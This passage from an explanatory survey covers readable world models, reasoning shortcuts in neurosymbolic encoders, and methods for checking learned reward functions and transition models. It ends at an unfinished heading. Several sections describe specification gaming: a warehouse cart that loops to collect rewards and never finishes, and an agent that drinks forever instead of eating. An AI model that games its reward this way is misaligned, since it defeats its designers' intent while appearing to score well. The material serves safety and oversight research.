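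Many of these rules have the form "if A, then B", which is true whenever A is false. An encoder can therefore satisfy them by never detecting an agent, a failure that *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls a constraint satisfaction shortcut. Andreoni and colleagues prevent it by letting such rules adjust only the encoder's output for B. They also keep the degrees of truth from settling near 0 or 1 too early in training. Both measures were needed in Two Rooms. The encoder's F1 score, which is 1 when it finds every instance of a concept and raises no false alarms, was 1.00 with both measures, 0.25 without the first, and 0.63 without the second.

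### Accuracy and planning

The researchers compared CGWM with two other models. NeSy-MM is a neurosymbolic model that received the same rules and labels. The neural model, from *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns both its encoder and its transition model, and its states have no named parts. To score its states, the researchers trained a probe on the true concepts. These are the F1 scores in Two Rooms after training on 3,200 trajectories:

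| | CGWM | NeSy-MM | LeWorldModel with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts, from an image | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All concepts, 40 steps ahead | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Agent and door only, 40 steps ahead | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

With only 50 trajectories, CGWM still scored 0.98 for predicting the agent and door 40 steps ahead, while LeWorldModel fell to 0.57. CGWM stays accurate that far ahead because the game has no randomness and the supplied rules are exact, so a correct first state leads to correct predictions any number of steps later. NeSy-MM had the same rules but started from a wrong state, which the rules could not correct.

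In the hard version of Two Rooms, which has six lava cells, CGWM's plans reached the goal in 96.3% of tests. The researchers then changed the game in two ways without retraining the encoder. One tripled the lava cells to 18. The other made the door open and close at every step once the agent had pressed the button, crushing an agent in the doorway. For the door change, they replaced CGWM's transition rules with new ones.

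| Test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms without lava, with button and door | 100% | 37.8% |
| Dense lava | 88.4% | rarely succeeded |
| Changed door | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, a sliding puzzle | 100% | 69.1% |

CGWM had an important advantage in this comparison because it had complete rules, while LeWorldModel had to learn them. In the changed-door test, LeWorldModel had no information that the door now behaved differently. The set-up also favoured LeWorldModel in some ways, since it received a reward signal at every training step and a new image every five actions while carrying out its plan. The door result mainly suggests that a person can update a model with little effort when its rules are separate from its encoder.

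CGWM's remaining failures probably come from the search for a plan, because they were concentrated in layouts that need long plans. Changing only the fuzzy logic used in planning also made a large difference with dense lava, where planning with the version used in training solved 68.6%.

Andreoni and colleagues point out that any plan CGWM finds is automatically safe, because under its rules lava ends the episode. That is true inside the model, but in the game it depends on whether the encoder recognizes the lava. An F1 that rounds to 1.00 can still include a few errors. If the encoder missed 0.5% of lava cells at random, it would mistake at least one of the 18 for floor in about 9% of layouts. The images were also easy to read, since each cell is a separate tile of 8 × 8 pixels and one image shows everything that matters. Images from a warehouse camera are harder to read because of glare,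 shadows and boxes that hide the floor.

### Symbols that the rules cannot tell apart

An encoder can satisfy every rule and label and still give its symbols the wrong meanings, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) formally defined it as an assignment of concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

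Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example with two symbols. A car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light, and its training labels say only "stop" or "go". An encoder that swaps the two symbols makes every decision correctly. Now someone reuses the encoder in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

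| Scene | Swapped encoder's label | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, no red light | Red light | Stops, correctly | **Drives on** |
| Red light, no pedestrian | Pedestrian | Stops, correctly | Stops needlessly |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly |
| Neither | Neither | Drives on, correctly | Drives on, correctly |

Both rules are correct and easy to read. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the swapped encoder already gets every scene right. The car's log would record a stop for a red light when the car had stopped for a pedestrian. A person would probably notice the error if they saw the log next to the camera image, but not if they read only the log.

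A swap is one of many shortcuts. "Neither" is the only reading that leads to "go", so the encoder must get that scene right. It can give each of the other three scenes any of the three readings that lead to "stop", so 3³ = 27 encoders fit the labels perfectly, and 26 of them are wrong. If the training data also include labelled emergencies, the encoder must recognise pedestrians correctly, and red lights too when there is no pedestrian. Four encoders remain, and three of them are wrong, but only about red lights in scenes with a pedestrian.

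Training on a second task is one of several remedies that Marconato and colleagues review:

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols directly | People mark pedestrians and red lights in the images | Expensive, and may require every combination of symbols |
| Add a rule | "Never red and green together" exposes a swap when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light | Someone has to find a true rule that separates the symbols |
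| Train on a second task | Emergencies separate pedestrians from red lights | Needs more labels, and may leave some shortcuts |
| Give a few examples of each symbol | New images get the symbol whose examples they most resemble | Each symbol's images have to look alike to the network |
| Require the symbols to be good enough to redraw the image | The encoder can't merge the two symbols | It can still swap them |
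| Process each object separately | The encoder can't confuse one object's properties with another's | Something has to find the objects first |

CGWM uses several of these. Its encoder processes each cell separately, its labels distinguish reaching the goal from stepping on lava, and its rules allow only one goal. This probably explains why so few labels were enough. Andreoni and colleagues warn that shortcuts may appear if the rules are less complete.

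The remedies have worked better on simple images than on real driving scenes. Marconato and colleagues report that none of four remedies, including direct labels and a few examples per symbol, prevented all shortcuts on a dataset of such scenes.

Researchers can sometimes find out in advance whether a task has shortcuts. Counting them by hand soon becomes impractical, since two yes-or-no symbols allow 256 mappings from true to predicted combinations and three allow almost 17 million. A tool called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of "pedestrian" and "red light", and examines when the rules allow only the intended meanings.

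After training, the best check is to compare the encoder's symbols with a set of images that people have labelled. Without such labels, engineers can train several encoders and see whether they assign the same symbols to the same inputs. If the encoders fit the data equally well but assign different symbols, the disagreement reveals a shortcut. Matching symbols can still be wrong, because the encoders may all make the same mistake. Models tend to be very confident by default, even about badly grounded symbols, but engineers can use disagreement between encoders to make a model less certain about ambiguous ones. A planner could then treat "possibly a pedestrian" as a pedestrian.

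### Planners whose states have no names

Many of the best-known planning agents don't use symbols, so nobody has to specify what the symbols mean. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which turns a game position into a list of numbers called a hidden or latent state, and searches through predicted latent states. It is trained only to predict moves, values and rewards, so the numbers can represent anything that helps with those predictions. A person can't write a rule that forbids lava in such a model, because no part of the state stands for lava.

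Dreamer also predicts latent states, but it has a decoder that turns them back into images. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), DreamerV3 learns its behaviour from the predicted latent states, not from the decoded images. Newer designs keep the latent state but change how the model handles time. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TWISTER, which uses a transformer, and R2I, which uses a structured state-space model.

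Researchers have tried to recover the meaning of latent states afterwards. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained MuZero with an added decoder on five games. The decoded boards in Go and Gomoku were accurate for familiar positions and a few steps ahead, but blurry after 20 steps. The Atari images were worse, with the ball missing in Breakout and the ghosts blurry in Ms. Pacman. Errors were larger in unfamiliar states. MuZero still played well, which Guei and colleagues attribute to planning that corrects the model's errors, although very large searches could weaken its play. The missing ball is hard to interpret because the latent state may have lost it, or the decoder may have failed to draw something so small.

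Probes have a similar problem. In one layer of DIAMOND, the other model that Zhang probed, a linear probe predicted the ball's horizontal position in Breakout less accurately than guessing the average would (an R² of −0.27), while a small neural network recovered it with an R² of 0.91. An engineer who had tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the layer did not encode the ball's position.

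Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 on three simple physical tasks. In most cases, probes recovered positions with errors 0–7% as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled data. Velocity errors were 3–22% on the same scale, and much larger for models that learned from images. This matters for safety because a planner that has a forklift's position but not its velocity can't predict whether the forklift will get out of the way.

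They also compared the latent states that each model predicted with the ones it later computed from real observations. For TD-MPC2 balancing a pole on a cart, the R² for predictions ten steps ahead was 0.97 when the model received exact positions and velocities, but only 0.30 when it received images. TD-MPC2 could solve tasks even when its predictions were this poor, so its success did not reveal the problem with its transition model. When the researchers removed the parts trained on the task and planned with the transition model alone, performance from images fell sharply on two of the three tasks.

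Decoded states can also look right when the agent fails. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), predicted states from a version of LeWorldModel decoded into plausible images even though control often failed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed how this can happen by giving a planner the exact state of the cart and pole and adding noise only to the transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly while the planner's performance fell.

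## Checking a learned reward function before use

A person can check every line of a readable reward function before training an agent on it. That check can miss serious faults, because each line gives the reward for a single step, while the agent maximizes the sum of rewards over many steps.

### Sensible lines, bad plan

Suppose the warehouse cart gets +1 for entering the packing zone and +10 for finishing its delivery, which it can do only from inside the zone. Both lines look sensible, since the small reward encourages the cart on its way to the large one. Let the discount factor be 0.99, and let the cart start just outside the zone. If it enters and then finishes, its return is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If it drives out again and re-enters on every second step, its return is:

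```
1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + ... = 1 / (1 - 0.99²) = 50.3
```

The cart therefore never finishes. To predict this, a reader would have to notice that the cart can collect the first reward repeatedly, which depends on the warehouse and isn't stated in the reward function. If a slow door let the cart re-enter only every ten steps, looping would return 10.5 and the cart would finish. It would also finish with a discount factor of 0.9, where looping returns 5.3 and finishing returns 10. A reader therefore can't tell whether the two lines are safe without also knowing the warehouse's layout and timing and the discount factor.

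DeepMind (2020) calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming and attributes it to the misspecified task, not the learning algorithm. With the same reward, a better planner would find the loop more reliably.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

One way to remove the loop is to charge the cart for leaving the zone. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, does this systematically. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

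```
γ Φ(s′) - Φ(s)
```

Whatever the cart gains by arriving in a state, it pays back on leaving. Over a whole trip these additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same whatever the cart does. The best course of action therefore stays the same. Here are four reward functions for the cart, with a potential of 0 everywhere outside the zone and after finishing:

| | +1 for entering | Finishing only | Shaped, Φ = 1 in the zone | Shaped, Φ = 50 in the zone |
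|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the zone | +1 | 0 | +0.99 | +49.5 |
| Wait in the zone | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| Leave the zone | 0 | 0 | −1 | −50 |
| Finish | +10 | +10 | +9 | −40 |
| Return from finishing at once | 10.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Return from looping forever | **50.3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward function in the last column produces exactly the same behaviour as a reward given only for finishing, but most readers would reject it because it takes 40 points from the cart for finishing. The one in the first column is the only one that fails, though it looks fine. Comparing a learned reward function with the one you would have written can therefore lead you to reject one that works or accept one that fails.

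The equivalence holds only if the planner looks far enough ahead. If it looked only one step ahead, a cart in the zone would wait forever, because finishing scores −40 and waiting scores −0.5.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell ran into the same difficulty in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), when they audited neural reward functions, which nobody could read directly. One network had learned to give 1 when an agent reached a goal block in a small grid, and 0 otherwise. A saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, suggested that the network looked mainly at the image after the move. The agent covers the goal in that image, so the researchers guessed that the network's rule was "1 if no goal is visible". They tested this on handmade images. The network gave almost 1 when the goal was deleted, and almost 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one,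 leaving the other visible.

The wrong rule did little harm in a new version of the grid with two goals, where agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. The network's output was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues note that the rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object. In the Atari game Seaquest, another network relied on the score shown on the screen. Hiding the score made its output much noisier, but an agent trained on the noisy rewards did somewhat comparably.

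If the first network had been a readable rule, anyone could have seen the mistake without saliency maps or handmade images. They would still have had to work out whether the mistake mattered, which depends on what else is in the grid.

### Faults that researchers read off reward trees

Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people for four simulated tasks and learned a reward tree for each. Agents trained on the trees did well on two of the tasks and badly on the other two.

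In one of the failures, a car must drive to a goal placed at random. The car always starts facing right, so goals on the right are easier to reach, and most of the successful drives in the data went straight ahead. The top two questions in the tree reward being close to the goal, which is sensible. Further down, the tree penalizes leaving a narrow corridor around the car's starting line and rewards facing away from the goal. This is causal confusion, in which the learned reward function rewards something that merely accompanies good behaviour. The trained car sometimes reached the goal and sometimes drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. Late in training, one episode of each kind ranked in the top 10% by learned reward.

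The other failure was in a maze with food in one corner. Most recorded runs that reached the upper third of the maze went on to the food. The method spreads a run's credit evenly over its steps, so it gave the whole upper third a high reward, and the agent had no reason to continue to the food. Bewley and Lecue suggest balancing the data better, or collecting comparisons while the agent trains, so that people can see the behaviour the current reward produces and mark it down.

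One risk of collecting comparisons during training is stopping too early. In another experiment, one person gave about 600 comparisons, roughly an hour's work, while an agent learned to land a spacecraft. When all the comparisons came in the first 100 episodes, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. Spreading the same number over more of the training produced a tree that penalized descending faster than 0.55 units, and the agent landed softly.

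Bewley and Lecue could explain these failures well using the trees, but they already knew that the agents had failed and what the true rewards were. Someone reading the trees beforehand would probably have questioned a reward for facing away from the goal, but a reward for being close to the ground would have been easier to accept, since a lander has to reach the ground.

In an example from Kalra and Brown, reading the reward function could have revealed a fault that watching the agent would not. The agent must keep a pole on a cart within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. Kalra and Brown trained a reward tree with three branches on random runs, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the limit. The tree rewards small pole angles but has no clear boundary for the cart's position. From the usual starting positions near the centre,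 agents trained on the tree still did about as well as agents trained on a neural reward function. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment. A person can check a tree this small for the track's limits, but only if they know the limits should be there.

### Experts and four numbers

Experiments with people suggest that even very short reward functions are hard to get right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid, with food and water in different corners. The agent should stay fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

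Of the 30 experts, 53% wrote reward functions whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues found that the experts typically judged how good each situation was on its own, while the agent maximizes the sum of the rewards. For example, suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed, −1 for being hungry and thirsty, and 0.5 as partial credit for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns at least 0.35 per step on average. If the food is six steps away, an agent that goes back and forth between food and water as intended earns at most about 0.32, even if it never gets thirsty on the way to the food. The best policy is then to drink forever and never eat, for much the same reason that the cart keeps re-entering the packing zone.

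Most of the experts (68%) also overfitted their reward functions to their choice of algorithm or settings. In separate computer experiments with 5,196 reward functions for this task, Booth and colleagues found that the functions' ranking under one set-up was largely unrelated to their ranking under another. Some did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99. A reward function that passes a test with one planner may therefore need retesting if the planner changes.

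The study measured mistakes in writing reward functions, so it doesn't show how often people catch mistakes when reading them. But the experts had chosen the four numbers themselves and could test them by training agents, so it seems unlikely that they would do much better with an unfamiliar tree of 20 leaves.

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) ran experiments comparing many ways of explaining a reward function and directly measured how well people understood it. The more features the reward function had, the less people understood it and the higher their workload. Showing people the reward function itself worked well at every level of complexity, which supports the case for readable rewards, but giving them all or nearly all of the information increased their workload. Abstractions, which describe the reward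 in broader terms, were the next most effective and reduced workload when the reward function was complex.

Understanding a reward function may not be enough to catch its faults. A person could know both of the cart's rewards and still not realise that the cart will loop.

### Robots that name the feature they are unsure of

People could check a learned reward function more efficiently if they knew where to look for faults. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) argues that people can teach an agent more efficiently when they can see the gaps in its understanding of their goals. Two studies from 2026 tested a version of this idea.

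*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system that looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose warehouse staff steer a cart by hand ten times, always passing the racking at about one metre but passing people at anything from 0.3 to 4 metres. Either they don't mind how close the cart gets to people, or they weren't paying attention to that distance. The system can't tell which from the recordings, so it names distance to people as the unclear feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account.

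Twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. The robot asked for new demonstrations in one of three ways: with no guidance, after showing what it would currently do, or after naming the feature it was unsure of. Demonstrations given after the robot named the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, measured as a share of the range between the worst and best possible trajectories in the test set. The other two kinds of request made the reward slightly worse, by 0.018 with no guidance and 0.016 after showing the behaviour.

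Much of this advantage came from the learning algorithm, which gave more weight to the named feature in those demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature changed what people paid attention to, but it didn't reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

In the second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people compared pairs of simulated trajectories instead of giving new demonstrations. The system could discard what it had inferred about the weak feature, to focus its questions on that feature, and it could tell people which feature to consider. Each change significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and the two worked better together. When the system named the feature, the twelve participants also found the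 questions easier to answer and the purpose of the questions clearer.

Directing attention so narrowly had a drawback in simulations. If people consider only their distance from the robot arm, for example, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. With one weak feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse.

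Both studies measured whether people gave better feedback. The researchers supplied the correct feature every time, so neither study tested whether people could find the weak feature unaided. The closest evidence comes from the first study, where people watched what the robot had learned to do and then decided what to correct. They often picked the wrong feature, even though the researchers had told them all four goals of the task.

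### Comparing pairs of trajectories

Some methods show people examples of what a reward function favours, so they don't have to work it out from the formula. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) pairs a piece of the agent's behaviour with an alternative that starts from the same state, and shows the average reward of each. If a car averages a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, a viewer can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving.

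A search algorithm picks the pairs of trajectories using six criteria. The two trajectories should be short and similar, have clearly different rewards, and start at a moment when the choice of action matters. The alternative should be realistic, and each pair should show something new.

The test used a neural network in place of a human reader. The network learned from 800 pairs of trajectories in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and puts out fires. It then predicted the rewards of new trajectories, and its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards. Pairs from the search were more informative than random ones, but a person would probably need to learn from far fewer than 800. The network also learned little from short trajectories, which people may find much easier to compare. Wehner and colleagues tested only one learned reward function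 and call for a study with people.

A viewer shown average rewards would also miss the cart's loop. Entering and finishing averages 5.5 per step, while looping averages 0.5, so the viewer would conclude that the reward function strongly favours finishing. The planner chooses the loop because it can keep collecting rewards there, whereas finishing ends the trip.

### Asking for the reasons behind a reward

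Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, deal with faults that show up only in situations missing from the data. Suppose a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers always stop for people walking dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. At least four reward functions fit these recordings:

| The reward function favours stopping for | Person with dogs | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
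|---|---|---|---|
| People | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| People with dogs | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| People or dogs (intended) | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops |

More recordings of the same kind can't separate reward functions that already fit the data. In REVEALE, a framework from Mahmud and colleagues, a tester instead asks for an explanation of the reward in a familiar scene, such as a person with dogs, and doesn't have to think of the case of a dog alone. The system gives the reward and each feature's contribution to it. If the dogs contribute almost nothing, the tester rejects the explanation. The system then offers the explanation from another reward function that fits the data, the tester picks the better of the two, and the algorithm rules out reward functions that conflict with that choice.

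If the explanations were random, each answer would on average halve the number of possible weighted-sum reward functions, so seven answers would rule out 99% of them. Real explanations aren't random, and the experiments used 64 ranked pairs for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. In five simulated domains, the method predicted which trajectories were better in new situations more accurately than learning from recordings alone did. The form of the explanation mattered, because saliency maps that showed only the size of each contribution marked lava as important without showing whether the agent should seek or avoid it.

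Mahmud and colleagues report no study with human testers, and their mathematical results assume that every answer is correct. If the reward function is a weighted sum, the most informative explanation is its list of weights, which someone who can read the function already has. The familiar scene would still help by prompting the reader to ask whether each weight makes sense. But a tester might reject a harmless reward function, such as the shaped one that subtracts 40 for finishing, because its numbers look unusual.

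### Judging imagined behaviour

The cart's loop is hard to find by reading but obvious to anyone who sees it. DeepMind's ReQueST, which the company described in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), lets people see such behaviour before the agent acts in the real world. It uses a transition model to imagine trajectories, asks a person to score each step, and trains a reward model on the scores. It looks for four kinds of trajectory:

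- those on which several versions of the reward model disagree most, because the scores will be most informative
- those with the highest predicted reward, which may expose loopholes
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which may include unsafe states
- those least like anything the person has already scored.

With the cart's reward function, the second kind would reveal the loop within four steps. The imagined cart would make a pointless trip out of the zone, because entering, leaving, re-entering and finishing returns 11.7, compared with 10.9 for finishing at once. The person watching could see this without knowing the discount factor or adding anything up.

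DeepMind first tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a simple navigation task, the agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during testing. Earlier methods never learned about the trap because they found the goal first and stopped exploring. ReQueST had generated hypothetical states in and around the trap, and its agent never crashed.

A follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), used real people in a first-person game about collecting objects. They spent 160 hours exploring the environment safely to provide data for the transition model, and 10 hours giving feedback on rewards. The resulting agent was competent, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than that of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the remaining unsafe events were mistakes by the people exploring.

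These results measure how safely the agents behaved, so they don't show what share of faults people noticed. The reward models were neural networks, so people can correct a reward function this way without being able to read it. But this method needs a good transition model, which took 16 times as many hours of human work as the reward feedback. If the cart's transition model leaves out skidding, every imagined trip across a wet floor will end safely, and the people judging those trips will approve them.

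## Finding errors in a transition model by inspecting its predictions

Someone who knows that real carts skid could still notice that the cart never skids in its imagined trips, without reading the transition model. They would only need to understand the model's predictions, which is possible even with a neural network if its states consist of named quantities. A research group at Oregon State University ran a series of studies on how well people find errors this way, all with the same strategy game.

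### The game and the agent

Tug of War is a two-player game that the group built with the engine of the video game StarCraft 2. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at their end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player picks a lane and buys buildings there that produce marines, banelings or immortals. Each building produces one unit per round. The units march down the lane by themselves and attack whatever they meet. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

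*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays this game by planning. Each state lists the health of each base, the buildings each player owns, the agent's unspent money, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of each lane. The transition model is a neural network that takes a state and both players' purchases and predicts the state 30 seconds later. The agent uses a second network to estimate the probability of winning and to rank actions.

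Before each round, the agent builds a search tree two rounds deep. It considers its 20 most promising actions and 10 replies to each, then 5 actions and 3 replies from every resulting state, which gives 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 possible futures. It picks the action that turns out best if the opponent always makes its strongest reply. After two days of training, the agent probably played better than most people with some experience of the game.

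Each future is a chain of small predictions. A person who knows the rules can check any one prediction without understanding the agent's overall plan, although nobody could check all 3,000 futures before every round.

### Thirteen lost games

The first people to inspect the trees were five of the system's builders, three software developers and two designers of the agent. They worked together for about four hours on 13 games that the agent had lost. Early rounds were unproductive, because almost every action had the same estimated chance of winning. The builders therefore went to moments just before that estimate suddenly dropped, and to moments when it varied widely between actions. There they found predictions that the rules of the game make impossible:

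- A base has almost no health left after one round and more health after the next, although damage in this game is permanent.
- The opponent has two immortals in a lane but owns no building that produces them.
- Neither player buys anything in the bottom lane, but the predicted number of marines there depends on what they buy in the top lane.
- The agent's base has about zero health, which should end the game, but the tree continues for another round and gives the agent a chance of winning.

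The last error may come from the search procedure or the win estimate rather than the transition model. The others are prediction errors, and the builders could find them in the tree even when the agent's chosen action looked reasonable.

Errors like these are easy to describe in general terms, so the team wrote a script that searched six of the lost games for predicted rises in base health. In four of them, the agent had predicted a rise shortly before it lost, and some of the predicted rises exceeded 10%. The script didn't search any games that the agent won, so the results don't show that the error caused the defeats. The builders suspected a lack of training data, because the agent usually won late in training and so rarely saw its own bases close to destruction.

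These five people knew the system better than anyone, and the study doesn't show how many errors they missed. Lam and colleagues warn that errors in such a tree are very hard to find without a structured procedure for inspecting it.

### A review procedure

*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents in a study of 22 students who knew strategy games but not AI. Half saw a planning agent's search tree. The other half saw a model-free agent's tree, which was only one level deep because that agent doesn't predict future states. The students with the full tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the others made 20. Nine of the 48 and four of the 20 were bug reports. This is weak evidence that predictions help people find errors, because a larger tree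 offers more to comment on and the researchers' count of bug reports included remarks that the explanation was confusing.

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the students had been doing two jobs at once. They had to work out how the agent reasoned, and they also had to invent a method for working it out. The group therefore gave later participants a method, which it adapted from the after-action review that the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from training exercises. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, introduced the version for AI. It has seven steps:

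1. A facilitator explains the setting, here the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The person assessing the agent says what did happen.
5. They say why they think it happened.
6. They write down what they learned from that decision.
7. At the end, they write down what they learned from all the decisions together.

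### Sixty-five players and ten bugs

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether this procedure helps. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken an AI course, and flipped a coin to decide who would use the review. Sessions lasted two hours, including a 30-to-40-minute tutorial. The researchers told everyone that the agent would lose and asked them to find problems in its decisions.

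Participants examined two decisions, each with five known bugs. Half of the bugs were in the transition model and half in the estimates of who would win. For each decision, everyone predicted what the agent would do, watched what it did, and then marked problems in part of its search tree. The review group also had to explain why the agent acted that way and say what they would change. In the tree, they had to finish one row before starting another. For each problem they marked, they had to say what was wrong, why, and what they would change, and they could add a label. The other group could move around the tree freely and only described what was wrong.

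| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of all ten bugs found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Recall for the transition model's bugs | 26% | 9% |
| Recall for bugs in the win estimates | 21% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were right (precision) | 18% | 12% |

Participants earned half the credit for a bug by marking the right place in the tree and the other half by describing the bug correctly. The paper's list of bugs seems to swap the type labels of two bugs, so the split by type may be slightly off. Khanna and colleagues state that people who used the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference. The share of bugs they found was about three times as high.

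This is a large improvement, but people using the review still missed about three-quarters of the bugs, and more than four-fifths of their reports didn't match any of the ten. Some of those reports may have been correct. The bugs came from the agent's own mistakes, and if the tree contained other mistakes, reporting them would have lowered a person's precision.

Without help, people would probably have found even fewer bugs in an unaltered tree. In pilot sessions, participants rarely noticed the bugs in their natural form, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. For example, they raised the predicted number of marines in one lane to 21, when the player had only four buildings to produce them. They left one bug unchanged, a single marine missing from a lane where nothing had changed, and nobody in the group without the review found it.

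The review may have helped partly because people who used it spent significantly more time on both decisions, although they didn't report a higher workload. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the questions or the row-by-row order.

People who used more labels about the game, the AI's predictions or counting tended to find more bugs (correlations of 0.45 to 0.54). For example, one participant noticed that a prediction listed nine marines in total but showed only six on the map. Labelling may have helped them think, but people who understood the tree better probably also wrote better labels.

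Both groups inspected the same tree from the same neural network, so the experiment is evidence for a way of reviewing predictions. It doesn't show whether a readable transition model would have made the bugs easier to find.

*Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, presents visual tools for using the review in complex environments.

### One rule, 26,540 violations

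Once a person has seen a base regain health, they don't have to look for the other cases by eye. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, turned the script from the earlier case study into a general method called C4RL, modelled on a way of testing language software. A database stores the states and actions in the agent's search trees. The user writes a query rule, which describes something that should never happen (or hardly ever), and the database returns every prediction that matches it. Rules come in three classes:

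| Class | What the rule examines | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| State | One predicted state | A lane contains an immortal, but the player has no building that produces them |
| Transition | A state and the state predicted to follow it | A base gains health |
| Symmetry | A prediction and the prediction for the mirrored situation | Swapping the two lanes doesn't swap the predicted units |

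To check symmetry rules, the system has to create mirrored situations and run the transition model on them, but it can check the other classes just by searching predictions the agent has already made.

Take the rule about base health, which can range from 0 to 2,000. To find violations for the enemy's top base, the user writes a condition like this:

```
health after  -  health before  >  5
```

The database pairs each state with every state that the transition model predicted from it, and tests the condition on each pair. Here are four pairs with illustrative numbers:

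| Health before | Predicted health after | Change | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1,450 | −150 | No |
| 1,450 | 1,450 | 0 | No |
| 1,991 | 1,994 | +3 | No, within the margin |
| 420 | 650 | +230 | **Yes** |

The margin of 5 matters because a neural network's predictions are seldom exact. With a margin of 0, the third pair would count as a violation too, and a reader couldn't tell from the total whether the model was slightly imprecise or badly wrong.

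The agent's developers ran this rule on one lost game of 29 decisions. It matched 26,540 of 103,520 predicted transitions, or about 26%. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents, so even an error this common was hard to detect from its record. However, the total doesn't show how many of these predictions changed the agent's action. Many are probably near-duplicates, since the branches of a tree start from the same position and may differ by only a building or two.

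Changing a rule slightly can help locate the cause of an error. The rule about immortals without buildings matched 663 states, 611 of them in the tree for the last decision before the defeat. The same rule for banelings, which are cheaper, matched only two. The developers suspected that the agent had rarely bought immortals during training and so had not learned that buildings produce them. An engineer could test this by adding training games with more immortals and running both rules again.

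Another rule matched 6,311 predictions, all in the first five rounds, in which a base loses health even though the opponent has no buildings and so no troops to attack it. As printed, the rule sets no minimum drop, so some matches may involve drops of a point or less.

### Can newcomers write the rules?

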